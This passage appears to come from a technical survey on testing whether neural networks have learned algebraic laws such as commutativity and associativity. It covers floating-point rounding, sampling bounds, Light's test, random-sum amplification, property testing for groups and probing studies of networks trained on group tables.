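Equality of class labels is transitive (if u and v share a label, and v and w share a label, then so do u and w), but equality within a tolerance ε is not. With ε = 0.1, 0 counts as equal to 0.08, and 0.08 to 0.16, but 0 does not count as equal to 0.16. One therefore cannot use the tolerance to sort elements into classes and define a quotient operation on them. Rounding every output to a grid does produce classes, but it separates close neighbours such as 0.49 and 0.51.

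Small differences can also add up when a computation applies a law many times. Suppose that regrouping any three elements changes the result by at most ε. For four elements, two regroupings move the brackets from the left end to the right end:

((a\*b)\*c)\*d → (a\*b)\*(c\*d) → a\*(b\*(c\*d)).

The two ends of this chain can differ by as much as 2ε. For n elements the same procedure takes n − 2 regroupings, so the bound is (n − 2)ε, which for 1,024 elements is 1,022 times the tolerance. The difference may be far smaller, because errors in different directions partly cancel. But it can also exceed this bound when the regrouping is inside a bracket, because the operation then acts on the changed result and may enlarge the error. A claim about long sequences therefore needs either a test on long sequences or a bound on how much the operation magnifies errors.

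The problem also affects non-numerical comparisons. Researchers sometimes ask a language model to judge whether one answer is better than another or the two tie. *TrustJudge* (2025) defines an inconsistency in which x ties with y and y ties with z, but x does not tie with z. If such a judge decides whether the two sides of a law are "the same", its verdicts may also fail to divide the outputs into classes.

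### Rounding error

Exact equality is too strict for most operations on real numbers, because computer addition itself breaks the associative law. Computers store real numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, and they round after every addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Then 1,000 + 4 = 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. So

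(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000 but 1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,010.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example in ordinary computer arithmetic. The expression (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The company also summed a list of eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results, all extremely close to the true total of zero.

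Floating-point addition of two numbers is still commutative, since a + b and b + a round the same exact sum. A layer that only adds its two inputs can therefore pass a bit-by-bit test of commutativity but fail one of associativity, and the failure would be due to rounding rather than to anything the network has learned.

Large networks constantly perform sums of this kind, and different hardware groups them differently. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) wanted anyone to be able to check every step of a model's training on their own machine. They required results to match bit for bit, which is stricter than matching to within one unit in the last stored digit. They therefore had to fix the order of every sum and settle details such as whether a multiplication followed by an addition rounds once or twice.

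A test of an algebraic law rarely needs such precision, but it does need a tolerance larger than the rounding error. Running the network twice on the same input is a poor way to measure that error. Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times and got identical bits each time. But when they computed one row of a matrix product on its own instead of in a batch of 2,048, some entries changed by as much as 1,669. Each entry was a sum of 4,096 products, some as large as a million. If a tester runs x\*y in one batch size and y\*x in another, part of the difference may come from the change in batch size. It is safer to use the same batch size for both, and to measure the rounding error separately by computing x\*y in several batch sizes.

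### What the top-scoring answer hides

If the tester takes a network's highest-scoring class as its answer, the test compares class labels instead of the outputs themselves. For example, an image network might give "cat" a probability of 0.51 for one order of its inputs and 0.99 for the other, with the rest going to "dog". The labels match even though the outputs are far apart. With "cat" probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499, the labels would differ despite nearly identical outputs.

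Comparing only the chosen labels can hide differences in the underlying scores. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran the same language models on three types of graphics processor, always taking the highest-scoring token. In 32-bit arithmetic, the gap between the two highest scores was identical to the last bit at only 4.0% of positions for one pair of processors and 2.3% for another. Yet across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the text differed on at most 0.51% of problems.

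A shift in the scores changes the top answer only if it exceeds the gap between the two highest scores. In these models the gap was usually wide, but at about 1% of positions it was below 0.1 (in natural-logarithm units). With 16-bit arithmetic, which rounds more coarsely, the typical shift between processors was 0.063, and between 31% and 100% of problems produced different text. Cooper and colleagues found that for small gaps, the share of positions at risk is roughly proportional to the size of the shift. Higher precision therefore makes changed answers rarer, but only exact agreement between the scores rules them out.

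In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four language models on the same questions while varying the other questions in the batch, and examined the token probabilities directly. The probability of a token varied noticeably between runs if it lay between 0.1 and 0.9, but much less if it was close to 0 or 1. For tests of algebraic laws, this suggests recording the gap between the two highest scores along with each answer. A violation may be rounding error if the gap is tiny, but probably isn't if the gap is wide on both sides of the equation.

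A coarser label can stay the same even when a token changes. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives the example of a model that writes "that" instead of "the", which may not affect whether its final answer is correct. Two outputs can therefore differ in both their scores and their text but still agree on the answer.

### The digit-image experiment

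Medina Grespan, Gupta and Srikumar (2021) report an early test of several laws at the level of labels in an appendix to *Evaluating Relaxations of Logic for Neural Networks*. They mainly studied how to turn logical rules into training objectives. They trained one small convolutional network to recognize handwritten digits, and two others to predict the last digit of the sum or of the product from a pair of digit images. Only the digit recognizer received labelled images. The other two learned from unlabelled pairs, through a rule requiring their answers to match the result computed from the recognizer's predicted digits.

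They then tested laws that were not used in training. For commutativity, they checked whether a network predicted the same digit when the two images were swapped. The networks lack closure, since they take images but output digits, so testing associativity required turning the first answer back into an image. For three images x₁, x₂ and x₃, the network first predicted a digit for x₁ and x₂. The researchers then picked a random test image of that digit and gave it to the network together with x₃. They did the same for the other grouping, repeated the random selection six times, and compared the most frequent final digit for each grouping. They tested the distributive law with a similar procedure that used both networks.

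The results below are for one of the better-performing training objectives, with 25,000 labelled digits. Accuracy, commutativity and associativity are averages over the sum and product networks.

| Unlabelled pairs in training | Accuracy | Commutative | Associative | Distributive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 66.5% | 63.0% | 51.8% | 44.7% |
| 5,000 | 91.8% | 91.4% | 89.3% | 84.1% |
| 25,000 | 96.1% | 97.5% | 96.5% | 94.1% |

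All the scores rise with accuracy, as expected, since a network that always gave the right digit would obey all three laws. In the last row, the network obeys the commutative law more often than it gets the answer right. If its mistakes in the two orders were independent, its answers would agree only about 92% or 93% of the time, so many of its mistakes must be the same in both orders.

Consistent misreading could produce this pattern. Suppose a network always reads a certain badly written 7 as a 1 but adds correctly. It gives 6 for that image and a 5, in either order. With a 4 added, (1 + 5) + 4 and 1 + (5 + 4) both give 0 modulo 10, although the right answer is 6. The network obeys both laws but is wrong each time. These scores measure whether a network's answers are consistent with each other, so they have to be read alongside its accuracy.

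In the first row, swapping the two images changes the networks' answer in 37% of cases. Misreading an image the same way in both positions would not cause this, so a network whose answer changes either reads an image differently on the left and on the right or combines the digits differently in the two orders. The averages don't show which of these happened, or whether the sum or the product network was mainly responsible.

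Voting over six draws can raise the associativity score. Suppose each drawn image leads to the right final digit with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Then at least four of the six draws are right 98.4% of the time, so the vote hides most of the errors. This makes the test less sensitive to one unlucky image, but the score then reflects the network, the images and the vote together, and the network could violate associativity more often when used without the vote.

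The vote also assumes congruence, meaning that the predicted digit depends only on which digits the images show and not on the handwriting. If one 7 leads to a final answer of 2 and another 7 leads to 6, the network has no single operation on digits, and taking the most frequent answer creates one, as it did for "low" and "high". Counting how often the six draws disagree would measure this dependence on handwriting. Because the test compares only the top-scoring digits, it can't show that the two groupings produce similar scores, let alone equal images.

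Some newer tests also compare labels but check different properties. *Aligning with Logic* (2024) checks whether a language model's preference between two items stays the same when their order changes, and whether its preferences over several items contain no cycles. It calls the first property commutativity. The associative law does not apply there, because a preference is not an item that the model could compare again. Kvinge and colleagues compare predicted elements on small group tables, where each element is its own class, so comparing labels is the same as comparing elements.

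*Casper* (2026) describes a network layer that forces outputs to satisfy given constraints, and reports accuracy and consistency on sums of up to 1,024 digit images. Consistency is how often the predicted digits add up to the predicted sum. A classifier that is right about each digit 99.5% of the time would get the sum of 1,024 images right in only about 0.6% of cases, since 0.995¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 0.006. But if it classifies each image the same way in every position and adds the predicted digits correctly, it is still perfectly consistent, and neither the order nor the grouping of the images affects its answer.

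## Choosing the test cases and how many are enough

Once a claim specifies what counts as equal, the tester has to choose which pairs or triples to compare. With five elements, a computer can check all 25 pairs and 125 triples. With 113 elements, there are 12,769 pairs and 1,442,897 triples, and with real vectors, nobody can check every case.

### Which claim each choice supports

Only checking every case shows that a law holds without exception. For associativity on a finite carrier set, this takes fewer queries than there are triples, because the tester has to query the network only once for each pair. With 113 elements, 12,769 queries fill the whole operation table, and a computer can then look up both sides of the associative law for every triple in seconds.

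If there are too many pairs to query them all, the tester can estimate the violation rate from a random sample. Sampling from the inputs the network receives in use estimates how often the law will fail there, while sampling uniformly estimates the share of all cases that fail, which makes it easier to compare networks. One rate limits the other only if the two distributions are similar. For example, if no case is more than 10 times as likely in use as in the test, a violation rate of 1% in the test means at most 10% in use.

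Uniform sampling mixes training cases with new ones. Tan and Huang, for instance, trained on 30% of the pairs for addition modulo 113. Checking a triple for associativity uses four pairs, two for each grouping, and all four are training pairs for only about 0.8% of triples (0.3⁴), so nearly every triple tests generalization. For commutativity, a pair and its mirror image are both training pairs about 9% of the time, so those cases are worth reporting separately.

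A tester can also search for counterexamples where they seem likely, such as among rare elements or input pairs for which the network's two highest output scores are close. One failure refutes the claim that a law holds exactly. But the share of failures in such a search is a poor estimate of the overall violation rate, because the tester chose cases that seemed likely to fail. A search that finds no failures doesn't bound the rate either, unless the tester knows how likely the search was to find one.

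### What 300 passes show

If the violation rate is p and the tester draws n cases independently, the probability that all of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% this falls below 5% at n = 299, so about 300 passes without a failure put the violation rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The 95% means that if the true rate were 1% or more, at most one such test in 20 would finish without a failure. As a rule of thumb, n passes without a failure give an upper limit of 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases.

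A test can allow one failure, but it then needs 473 cases for the same 1% limit. The tester has to fix the number of cases beforehand, because someone who starts again after every failure will eventually get 300 clean cases in a row from almost any network.

The cases must also be independent. Testing all 8,000 triples formed from 20 randomly drawn elements still samples only 20 elements. Suppose 2% of elements break the associative law in every triple that contains them, so almost 6% of triples fail. The 20 elements have a 67% chance of including none of these, in which case all 8,000 triples pass.

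### What accuracy alone guarantees

If the target satisfies a law, an accurate network must satisfy it on most inputs. Suppose the target is commutative and the network's accuracy over all ordered pairs is a. The network's outputs for x\*y and y\*x can differ only if at least one of them is wrong. Each wrong output affects at most two ordered pairs, (x, y) and (y, x), so at most a fraction 2(1 − a) of ordered pairs violate the law.

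For associativity, let the target be a group with n elements, and write xy for the correct product. The two groupings of x, y and z use four cells: (x, y), (xy, z), (y, z) and (x, yz). If the network is right on all four, both groupings give the correct result, so every failing triple involves a wrong cell. Each cell (p, q) fills each of these four roles in exactly n triples. For example, it is (xy, z) when z = q and xy = p, and in a group each x has exactly one y with xy = p. One wrong cell can therefore cause at most 4n of the n³ triples to fail. If the network is right on a fraction a of the n² cells, it has (1 − a)n² wrong cells, so at most a fraction 4(1 − a) of triples violate the law.

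| Accuracy on all pairs | Commutative for at least | Associative for at least |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| 99% | 98% | 96% |
| 95% | 90% | 80% |
| 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 75% | 50% | 0% |

If a network is 99% accurate on addition modulo 113, passing 97% of associativity tests shows little beyond that accuracy. A score well above the minimum guaranteed by its accuracy is more informative, because it means the network's mistakes tend to be consistent with one another. For example, the digit-image networks scored 97.5% on commutativity, while their accuracy guaranteed only about 92%.

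In these formulas, a is the accuracy over all pairs, drawn uniformly. If a network trained on 30% of the pairs is right on all of those and on 98% of the rest, a is 98.6%.

The factor of 4 also depends on the target being a group. Suppose the target returns 0 for every pair of numbers from 0 to 9, and the network's only mistake is 0\*0 = 1. The network is 99% accurate, but 180 of the 1,000 triples fail because nearly every product is 0, which means that many triples involve computing 0\*0. For example, (5\*2)\*0 = 0\*0 = 1, but 5\*(2\*0) = 5\*0 = 0.

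### One wrong cell in 12,769

Suppose a network has learned addition modulo 113 perfectly except for one cell, p\*q, where p and q are different and neither is 0. Its accuracy is 99.992%. The wrong cell can enter a triple (x, y, z) in four ways, each of which covers 113 triples:

- x = p and y = q, so x\*y is wrong
- x + y = p and z = q, so the last step of (x\*y)\*z is wrong
- y = p and z = q, so y\*z is wrong
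- x = p and y + z = q, so the last step of x\*(y\*z) is wrong

That makes 452, but the triples (p, q, 0), (0, p, q) and (p, 0, q) each appear twice. In all three, the same wrong answer turns up on both sides, so the law holds. For example, (p\*q)\*0 and p\*(q\*0) both equal p\*q. Removing both appearances of each leaves 452 − 6 = 446 failures. (The count is 447 if exactly one of p and q is 0, 448 if both are, and 444 if they are equal but not 0.)

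Associativity fails on 446 of the 1,442,897 triples, or 0.031%. A test of 300 random triples misses every failure about 91% of the time, and finding one with 95% probability takes about 9,700 triples. A commutativity test is less likely to catch this mistake, because only two ordered pairs fail and 300 random pairs miss them both 95% of the time. If the wrong cell were on the diagonal, no pair would fail.

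Other operations can violate associativity even more rarely. The Universe of Disco's *Operations that are not quite associative* (2018) gives one with a single failing triple: x\*y is 0 for all x and y, except that 2\*1 = 2. (2\*1)\*1 = 2\*1 = 2, but 2\*(1\*1) = 2\*0 = 0. Every other triple passes, however large the set is. With 113 elements, a tester would have to draw about 4.3 million random triples, three times as many as exist, for a 95% chance of drawing the failing triple.

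### Light's test

A complete check of associativity doesn't always have to go through every triple. Goldreich and Tauber (2024), in *On Testing Group Properties*, credit F. W. Light with the observation, made in 1949, that it can be enough to try a few elements in the middle position. Call an element g safe if (x\*g)\*y = x\*(g\*y) for all x and y. If a and b are safe, then so is a\*b:

x\*((a\*b)\*y) = x\*(a\*(b\*y)) = (x\*a)\*(b\*y) = ((x\*a)\*b)\*y = (x\*(a\*b))\*y.

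Each step regroups three factors that have a or b in the middle. So if some safe elements generate the carrier set, meaning that combining them can produce every element, then all elements are safe and the operation is associative.

The earlier network adds modulo 5 correctly except that 4\*3 = 1. Since 1\*1 = 2, 2\*1 = 3, 3\*1 = 4 and 4\*1 = 0, the element 1 generates all five elements, and Light's test needs only the 25 triples with 1 in the middle. The table below shows (x\*1)\*y, followed by x\*(1\*y) where the two differ.

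| x \ y | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| **1** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **2** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **3** | 4 | 0 | 1 | **1 ≠ 2** | 3 |
| **4** | 0 | 1 | **2 ≠ 1** | 3 | 4 |

The two differences prove that the operation is not associative, but they don't establish how often associativity fails. The violation rate is 8% (2 in 25) among the triples checked here and 11.2% (14 in 125) over all triples.

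The saving depends on the operation. The blogger adamant (2021), in *Associativity and general identity testing*, explains that if every row and column of the table contains each element exactly once, as in a group, about log₂ n elements suffice to generate the rest, which is at most 7 for 113 elements. Taking the larger of two numbers saves nothing, because the result is always one of the inputs. No element can be generated from the others, so the test has to try all n elements as the middle operand.

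### Testing random sums

In 1996, Sridhar Rajagopalan and Leonard Schulman found a faster test that works for any finite operation. It compares the two groupings for random collections of elements instead of single elements. Such a collection is called a formal sum and is written with plus signs that only list its members, so the collection containing 1 and 2 is written 1 + 2. To multiply two sums, one multiplies every member of the first by every member of the second and keeps the results that occur an odd number of times, because counting is modulo 2.

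The operation with one failing triple shows how this works. On three elements, its table is:

| \* | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 0 | 2 | 0 |

1. Toss a coin for each element to decide whether it goes into the sum A, and do the same for B and C. Suppose this gives A = 1 + 2, B = 0 + 1 and C = 1.
2. Compute AB. The four products are 1\*0 = 0, 1\*1 = 0, 2\*0 = 0 and 2\*1 = 2. Since 0 occurs three times and 2 once, both stay, and AB = 0 + 2.
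3. Compute (AB)C. The products are 0\*1 = 0 and 2\*1 = 2, so the result is again 0 + 2.
4. Compute BC. The products are 0\*1 = 0 and 1\*1 = 0, which cancel, so BC is empty. Then A(BC) is empty as well.
5. Compare the results. They differ, so the operation is not associative.

For this operation, the two sides differ exactly when A contains 2 and both B and C contain 1. This happens with probability 1/8, whether there are three elements or 113. A random triple of elements would fail with probability 1/27 if there are three elements and 1/1,442,897 if there are 113. *An Amplification Trick and STOC 2010* (2010) calls this amplification because one failing triple of elements makes at least an eighth of all triples of sums fail.

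The same minimum holds for every operation that is not associative. Suppose the law fails for the elements a, b and c, and let A be a random sum that replaces a. Each sum that contains a can be paired with the otherwise identical sum that doesn't. Adding a to the sum changes the difference between (A\*b)\*c and A\*(b\*c), so the difference can't be zero for both members of the pair. At least half of the sums therefore reveal a failure. Replacing b and then c in the same way at most halves this fraction each time, so at least 1/8 of the triples of sums reveal a failure.

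Repeating the test 23 times brings the probability of missing a failure below 5%. Each round takes a number of lookups proportional to n², so 23 rounds on 10,000 elements need about 2.3 billion lookups, whereas an exhaustive check would cover a trillion triples. A failed round can also be used to find a counterexample. If A is split into two halves, at least one half still fails, so repeatedly halving A, B and C narrows the failure down to three elements.

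The method works for equations in which each variable occurs once on each side. It doesn't cover the distributive law, a × (b + c) = a × b + a × c, because a occurs twice on the right. In *Classifying Identities*, Dudek, Fischer and colleagues (2026) give the first method for testing that law that is faster than checking all triples. It takes time proportional to about n^2.37. They also show that counting the triples that obey the law takes about n³ steps, assuming a conjecture from complexity theory. A fast test may therefore find that the law fails somewhere without giving the violation rate.

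If the addition table is already known to be a commutative group, there is a simpler way to check whether a multiplication table obeys the distributive law. Ding (2026), in *Fake It Until You Make It*, takes the products of a few elements that generate the group under addition, uses the distributive law to compute all the other products, and compares the result with the given table. Modulo 5, the element 1 generates everything under addition, and 1 × 1 = 1. Since 3 × 4 is (1 + 1 + 1) × (1 + 1 + 1 + 1), it must equal the sum of twelve 1s, which is 2. The law holds exactly if all 25 cells match. Ding's method runs in O(n²) time, uses no randomness, and can also determine whether the two tables form a ring, which requires multiplication to be associative too.

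### Violation rate and distance to the nearest group

The violation rate for associativity is the share of triples that fail. Another measure is the distance to the nearest group, which is the smallest share of the table's cells that would have to change to make it the table of a group. For the network with one wrong cell, this distance is 1 in 12,769, or 0.008%, and the violation rate is about four times as large.

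A table close to a group must have a low violation rate. If its distance from the nearest group is d, the accuracy bound with that group as the target limits the rate to 4d. But a table with a low violation rate can be far from every group. The earlier network that returns 0 for every pair is associative, yet it agrees with any group table on five elements in only 5 of the 25 cells, because a group table contains each element once in every row.

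To rule out such cases, one can require the operation to be cancellative, meaning that x\*y = x\*y′ implies y = y′ and x\*y = x′\*y implies x = x′. A finite operation that is associative and cancellative is a group. Goldreich and Tauber leave open whether an operation that is close to an associative one and close to a cancellative one must be close to a group. For smaller shares of associative triples, *Partial associativity and rough approximate groups* (2019) shows that an operation defined on only some of the pairs can have many associative triples without agreeing with a group operation on any substantial set of pairs.

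An accurate network's output table has only one nearest group table. *Quasigroups in cryptology* (2010) reports that two different group tables on the same n elements differ in at least 6n − 18 cells if n is odd and greater than 50. For 113 elements this is 660 cells, so a network with fewer than 330 wrong cells (accuracy above about 97.4%) is closer to its target than to any other group table.

Less accuracy is enough to identify which kind of group the network has learned. Goldreich and Tauber (2023) noted in the first version of their paper that the tables of two groups that are not the same up to renaming differ in at least 2/9 of their cells. A network that matches one group on more than 8/9 of all pairs therefore cannot match a group of another kind equally well. The two kinds of four-element group described earlier, addition modulo 4 and binary addition without carrying, are close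 to the 2/9 minimum because their tables differ in 4 of 16 cells.

### Testing for a nearby group

Confirming that a table is exactly a group table requires reading every cell, because changing any cell of a group table makes a row repeat an element. Property testing relaxes the question so that reading only some of the cells can be enough. With high probability, a property tester must accept group tables and reject tables whose distance from every group table exceeds a chosen ε. It may give either answer for tables in between.

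*Spot-Checkers* (Ergün, Kannan and colleagues, 1999) gave the first such tester for groups. Its associativity check fixes two of the three elements at random and tries every value of the third, for each of the three positions. The paper gives a running time of about n^1.5/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors, for tables that might not be cancellative. Goldreich and Tauber believe one of the proofs has a gap that affects this result. They keep the associativity check, add a faster check for repeated values in rows and columns, and prove that the combined test works in about n/ε steps.

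Goldreich and Tauber's proof repairs the table by majority vote. To correct x\*y, each element r casts a vote, which is found by taking the c for which r\*c = y and computing (x\*r)\*c. In a group this always equals x\*y. For 4\*3 in the faulty table modulo 5, the five votes are 1, 2, 2, 1 and 2, so the majority gives the correct sum, 2. With 113 elements, a single wrong cell would affect only a few of the votes. They prove that if a table passes their checks with reasonable probability, voting turns it into a group table that differs from the original in few cells.

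*Sublinear Time Algorithms for Abelian Group Property Testing* (Bshouty, 2026) tests whether a table is a commutative group without checking the laws. Its simpler tester looks for a few elements that generate the table, uses them to construct a reference group, and matches each element of that group with an element of the table. If the matching isn't one-to-one, it rejects the table. Otherwise it draws random pairs and checks whether the table gives the same results as the reference group.

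For 113 elements, a tester could start from one element g and compute g\*g, (g\*g)\*g and so on, using 112 queries. If g generates a group, this sequence reaches every element once, and its k-th element corresponds to k under addition modulo 113. If the learned operation then matches this group on another 299 random pairs, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the two differ on less than 1% of all pairs. The accuracy bounds then imply violation rates below 2% for commutativity and 4% for associativity. This takes 411 queries in total, compared with 12,769 for checking every pair.

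Bshouty's faster version draws about √n random elements of the reference group and checks whether any two of them match the same element of the table, without computing the whole matching. It takes about √n + 1/ε steps, again leaving out logarithmic factors, and works even if the number of elements is unknown.

These methods may reject a trained network that is over 99% accurate, because an error early in the sequence g, g\*g, … affects every later term. If the target is known, the tester also doesn't need to construct a reference group. It can just measure the network's accuracy against the right answers, and on uniformly drawn pairs the error rate is an upper estimate of the distance to the nearest group. Property testers are more useful when nobody knows which group, if any, a network has learned.

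Once there is good evidence that the network's table is close to that of a group, a few random pairs are enough to test whether the group is commutative. Goldreich and Tauber point out that in a non-commutative group, at least 3/8 of all pairs give different results in the two orders. If the network's table is within 1% of such a group, at least 35.5% of pairs in the table still give different results, so the probability that seven random pairs all commute is below 5%. Without evidence for a nearby group, seven commuting pairs would be almost no evidence that the operation is commutative.

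### Choosing a method for a black box

A tester with black-box access can only send a network inputs and read its outputs, and this is often the only access available. Each query takes much more work than a lookup in a stored table. For a network said to add modulo 113, the options compare as follows, where "confidence" means 95% confidence.

| Method | Queries | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
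| Read the whole table, then check all triples or use Light's test | 12,769 | the operation is associative |
| Read the whole table, then test random sums 23 times | 12,769 | the operation is associative, with at most a 5% chance of missing a failure |
| Check 299 random triples | up to 1,196 | with confidence, fewer than 1% of triples violate associativity |
| Construct a group from one element, then check 299 random pairs | 411 | with confidence, the table is within 1% of a commutative group |
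| Compare 299 random pairs with the correct sums | 299 | with confidence, the table is within 1% of addition modulo 113 |

Reading the whole table makes sense at this size. Random sums save no queries, since the network can't take a formal sum as input and the tester has to look up each product separately. They start to help when the table has thousands of rows, where storing it is feasible but checking every triple is slow.

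Most of these methods do not apply directly to a layer that merges real vectors. Light's test, random sums and the property testers all assume a finite carrier set and exact equality, and the proofs use long chains of equations that a numerical tolerance would break. If the vectors fall into classes that form a congruence, one can apply the finite methods to the table of classes. Otherwise only random sampling is left, with fresh vectors for each triple. The accuracy bounds do not automatically carry over, because the merged vectors that enter the second step may be distributed quite differently from the inputs used to measure accuracy, as in the example where almost every product was 0.

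## Testing whether the order of the inputs matters

Commutativity is the easiest law to test, and the tester doesn't need to know the right answer. Software engineers call the method metamorphic testing. They run a program on two related inputs and check that the outputs are related as expected. *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to reasoning in language models. One of its 20 tests shuffles the premises of an argument and checks that the model's verdict stays the same.

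For a learned operation, the procedure is:

1. Draw pairs (x, y) of different elements from the stated distribution. Pairs with x = y pass automatically, and on five elements they make up a fifth of the table.
2. Run the network on (x, y) and on (y, x) under the same conditions.
3. Count a pass if the two answers are equal, even if both are wrong.
4. If the network's answers vary from run to run, also run (x, y) twice and count how often the answer changes without a swap.
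5. Compare the share of passes with the score that a network without the claimed structure would get on the same pairs.

The last step is the hard one, because a network can score 100% for reasons that have little to do with order.

### Equal answers for other reasons

An untrained network often scores very well on this test. Kvinge and colleagues found that during the first few epochs (passes through the training data), their networks tended to predict the same wrong element for every pair, so swapping the inputs changed nothing. A network that always gives the correct answer for a commutative operation also scores 100%, even if it is a look-up table that stores 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 as unrelated entries. Both networks do obey the commutative law, but their scores are no evidence that either has learned anything about order. Most of an accurate network's score follows from its accuracy alone.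 Distinguishing a look-up table from a network that uses the law requires other evidence, such as an internal component that copies the answer for the swapped pair even when that answer is wrong.

Kvinge and colleagues therefore compare two scores. Symmetric consistency is the share of mirror pairs, such as 3 + 4 and 4 + 3, for which the network gives the same answer to both sums. Equal-value consistency is the same measure over all pairs of sums with the same correct result, such as 3 + 4 and 1 + 1 modulo 5. Addition modulo 5 has 10 mirror pairs and 50 pairs of sums with equal results, so we can work out both scores by hand for four networks.

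| Network | Accuracy | Symmetric consistency | Equal-value consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| returns 0 for every pair | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| right except that 4 + 3 gives 1 | 96% | 90% | 92% |
| right except that 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 both give 1 | 92% | 100% | 88% |
| always right | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Symmetric consistency is the higher of the two only in the third row, because that network makes the same mistake in both orders. The comparison is uninformative for a constant or perfect network, so it is most useful partway through training.

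### Networks trained on group tables

Kvinge and colleagues trained multilayer perceptrons and transformers on seven cyclic groups (addition modulo n, with n from 64 to 512), on the permutations of four, five and six objects, and on five dihedral groups (each the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon). The results on commutativity come from the cyclic groups, since only those are commutative.

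The main example is a set of five transformers trained on 80% of the 10,000 pairs for addition modulo 100. Symmetric consistency uses only mirror pairs whose two orders are both in the test set. If the split is random, about 200 of the 4,950 mirror pairs meet this condition, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

Both scores fell after the initial phase of constant predictions, and equal-value consistency fell much further. Both then rose to nearly 1, with symmetric consistency rising faster. Kvinge and colleagues suggest that the networks may match swapped pairs by a separate mechanism, which they would count as evidence of a concept of commutativity.

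A simpler possibility is that a half-trained transformer gives matching answers to 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 because the inputs are similar. The two sums contain the same tokens, and a transformer represents a token in much the same way in either position, apart from a signal that marks the position. Kvinge and colleagues note that this makes transformers better suited to commutativity. Equal-value consistency controls for the shared result but not for the shared tokens, because equal sums such as 3 + 4 and 1 + 6 share no tokens.

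The non-commutative groups could serve as the missing control. Among the 120 permutations of five objects, only about 5% of pairs of different elements give the same result in both orders. If a half-trained transformer gave the same answer for both orders far more often than that, and its answers were well spread over the elements, the excess would probably come from the architecture.

Another test removes one element g′ from both input positions during training, then compares the network's answers for g′\*g and g\*g′. Consistency did not recover after its initial drop, but it stayed above 1/|G|, where |G| is the number of elements. This baseline is the rate at which two independent guesses would agree if every answer were equally likely, which is 1% for addition modulo 100. A network that favors some answers can exceed it by chance. If it used only ten answers for these pairs, equally often,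 unrelated answers would agree 10% of the time. Comparing g′\*g with h\*g′ for a randomly chosen h would be a fairer control, since it keeps the network's preferences among answers.

A transformer that uses the same vector for g′ on the left and on the right is also more likely to give the same answer in both orders, even if training never changed that vector. A multilayer perceptron with one-hot inputs has separate weights for g′ in each position, and neither set receives any training signal if g′ never appears in training. Any agreement between the perceptron's answers for the two orders must therefore come from g, which did appear in training, or from a general preference for certain answers.

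The last test compares internal activations using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Kvinge and colleagues found that activations for mirror pairs were more similar than those for other sums with equal results, but this could also be because mirror pairs share the same tokens. They took the idea from an earlier study of language models, *Probing the Limits of Mathematical World Models in LLMs* by Kvinge, Coda and colleagues, which reported mixed results and representations that were not robust.

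Kvinge and colleagues consider each of these tests weak evidence on its own. In their summary table, they mark commutativity as captured in all three, but they conclude more cautiously that the networks "appear to learn some notion of commutativity but this is not robust".

### The identity element and subgroups

Kvinge and colleagues also looked for signs that their networks treat the identity element e as special. If a network had learned the rule e\*g = g, its accuracy on pairs containing e might rise before its overall accuracy. In every experiment the two rose together. The networks could not reliably compute e\*g when g was absent from training.

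One reason they offer is that the rule is of little use to the network. It covers only 2|G| − 1 of the |G|² pairs, which is 199 out of 10,000 for addition modulo 100, whereas commutativity applies to every pair. The test with unseen elements may also be too hard to pass. Unless a network shares weights between its input and output symbols, nothing in training connects the 7 in "0 + 7" with the 7 in the answer.

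The search for subgroups was more successful. A subgroup is a subset that forms a group under the same operation, such as the even numbers under addition modulo 100. Kvinge and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a network's activations, to detect whether both inputs belonged to a given subgroup. If the activations still identify the two inputs, a probe can learn to recognize any set of elements, even if the network has learned no algebra. The researchers therefore also trained probes on random subsets of the same size. The probes generally did much better on subgroups, especially in later layers.

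This control leaves open the possibility that the probe gets its advantage from the network's answer. A subgroup is closed, so the product of two inputs carries information about whether both belong to it. For example, if the product of two permutations of five objects is odd, the two can't both be even. On a sample in which half the pairs lie in the subgroup of even permutations, a probe given only whether the product was even could be right 83% of the time. The product gives far less information about membership in a random subset. A probe given only the correct answer would show how much of the advantage comes from the answer.

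The results also varied between runs. Some networks predicted the operation accurately while their probes performed close to chance. For permutations of five objects, the probes failed on transformers that converged within 20 to 50 epochs but succeeded on those that took more than 100. Kvinge and colleagues recommend training many networks with different settings and starting weights before drawing conclusions.

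### Ruling out calculation and blindness to order

Chang, Lin and Wu (2024), in *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, had already used stricter controls. They reset GPT-2's weights so that it knew no arithmetic, then trained it on sums of up to six terms modulo 7, 11 and 13. For each sum in the commutativity test, the training set contained exactly one other ordering of the same terms. For example, they trained the network on 6 + 3 + 5 + 3 + 5 + 2 = 3 modulo 7 and tested it on 2 + 3 + 3 + 5 + 5 + 6.

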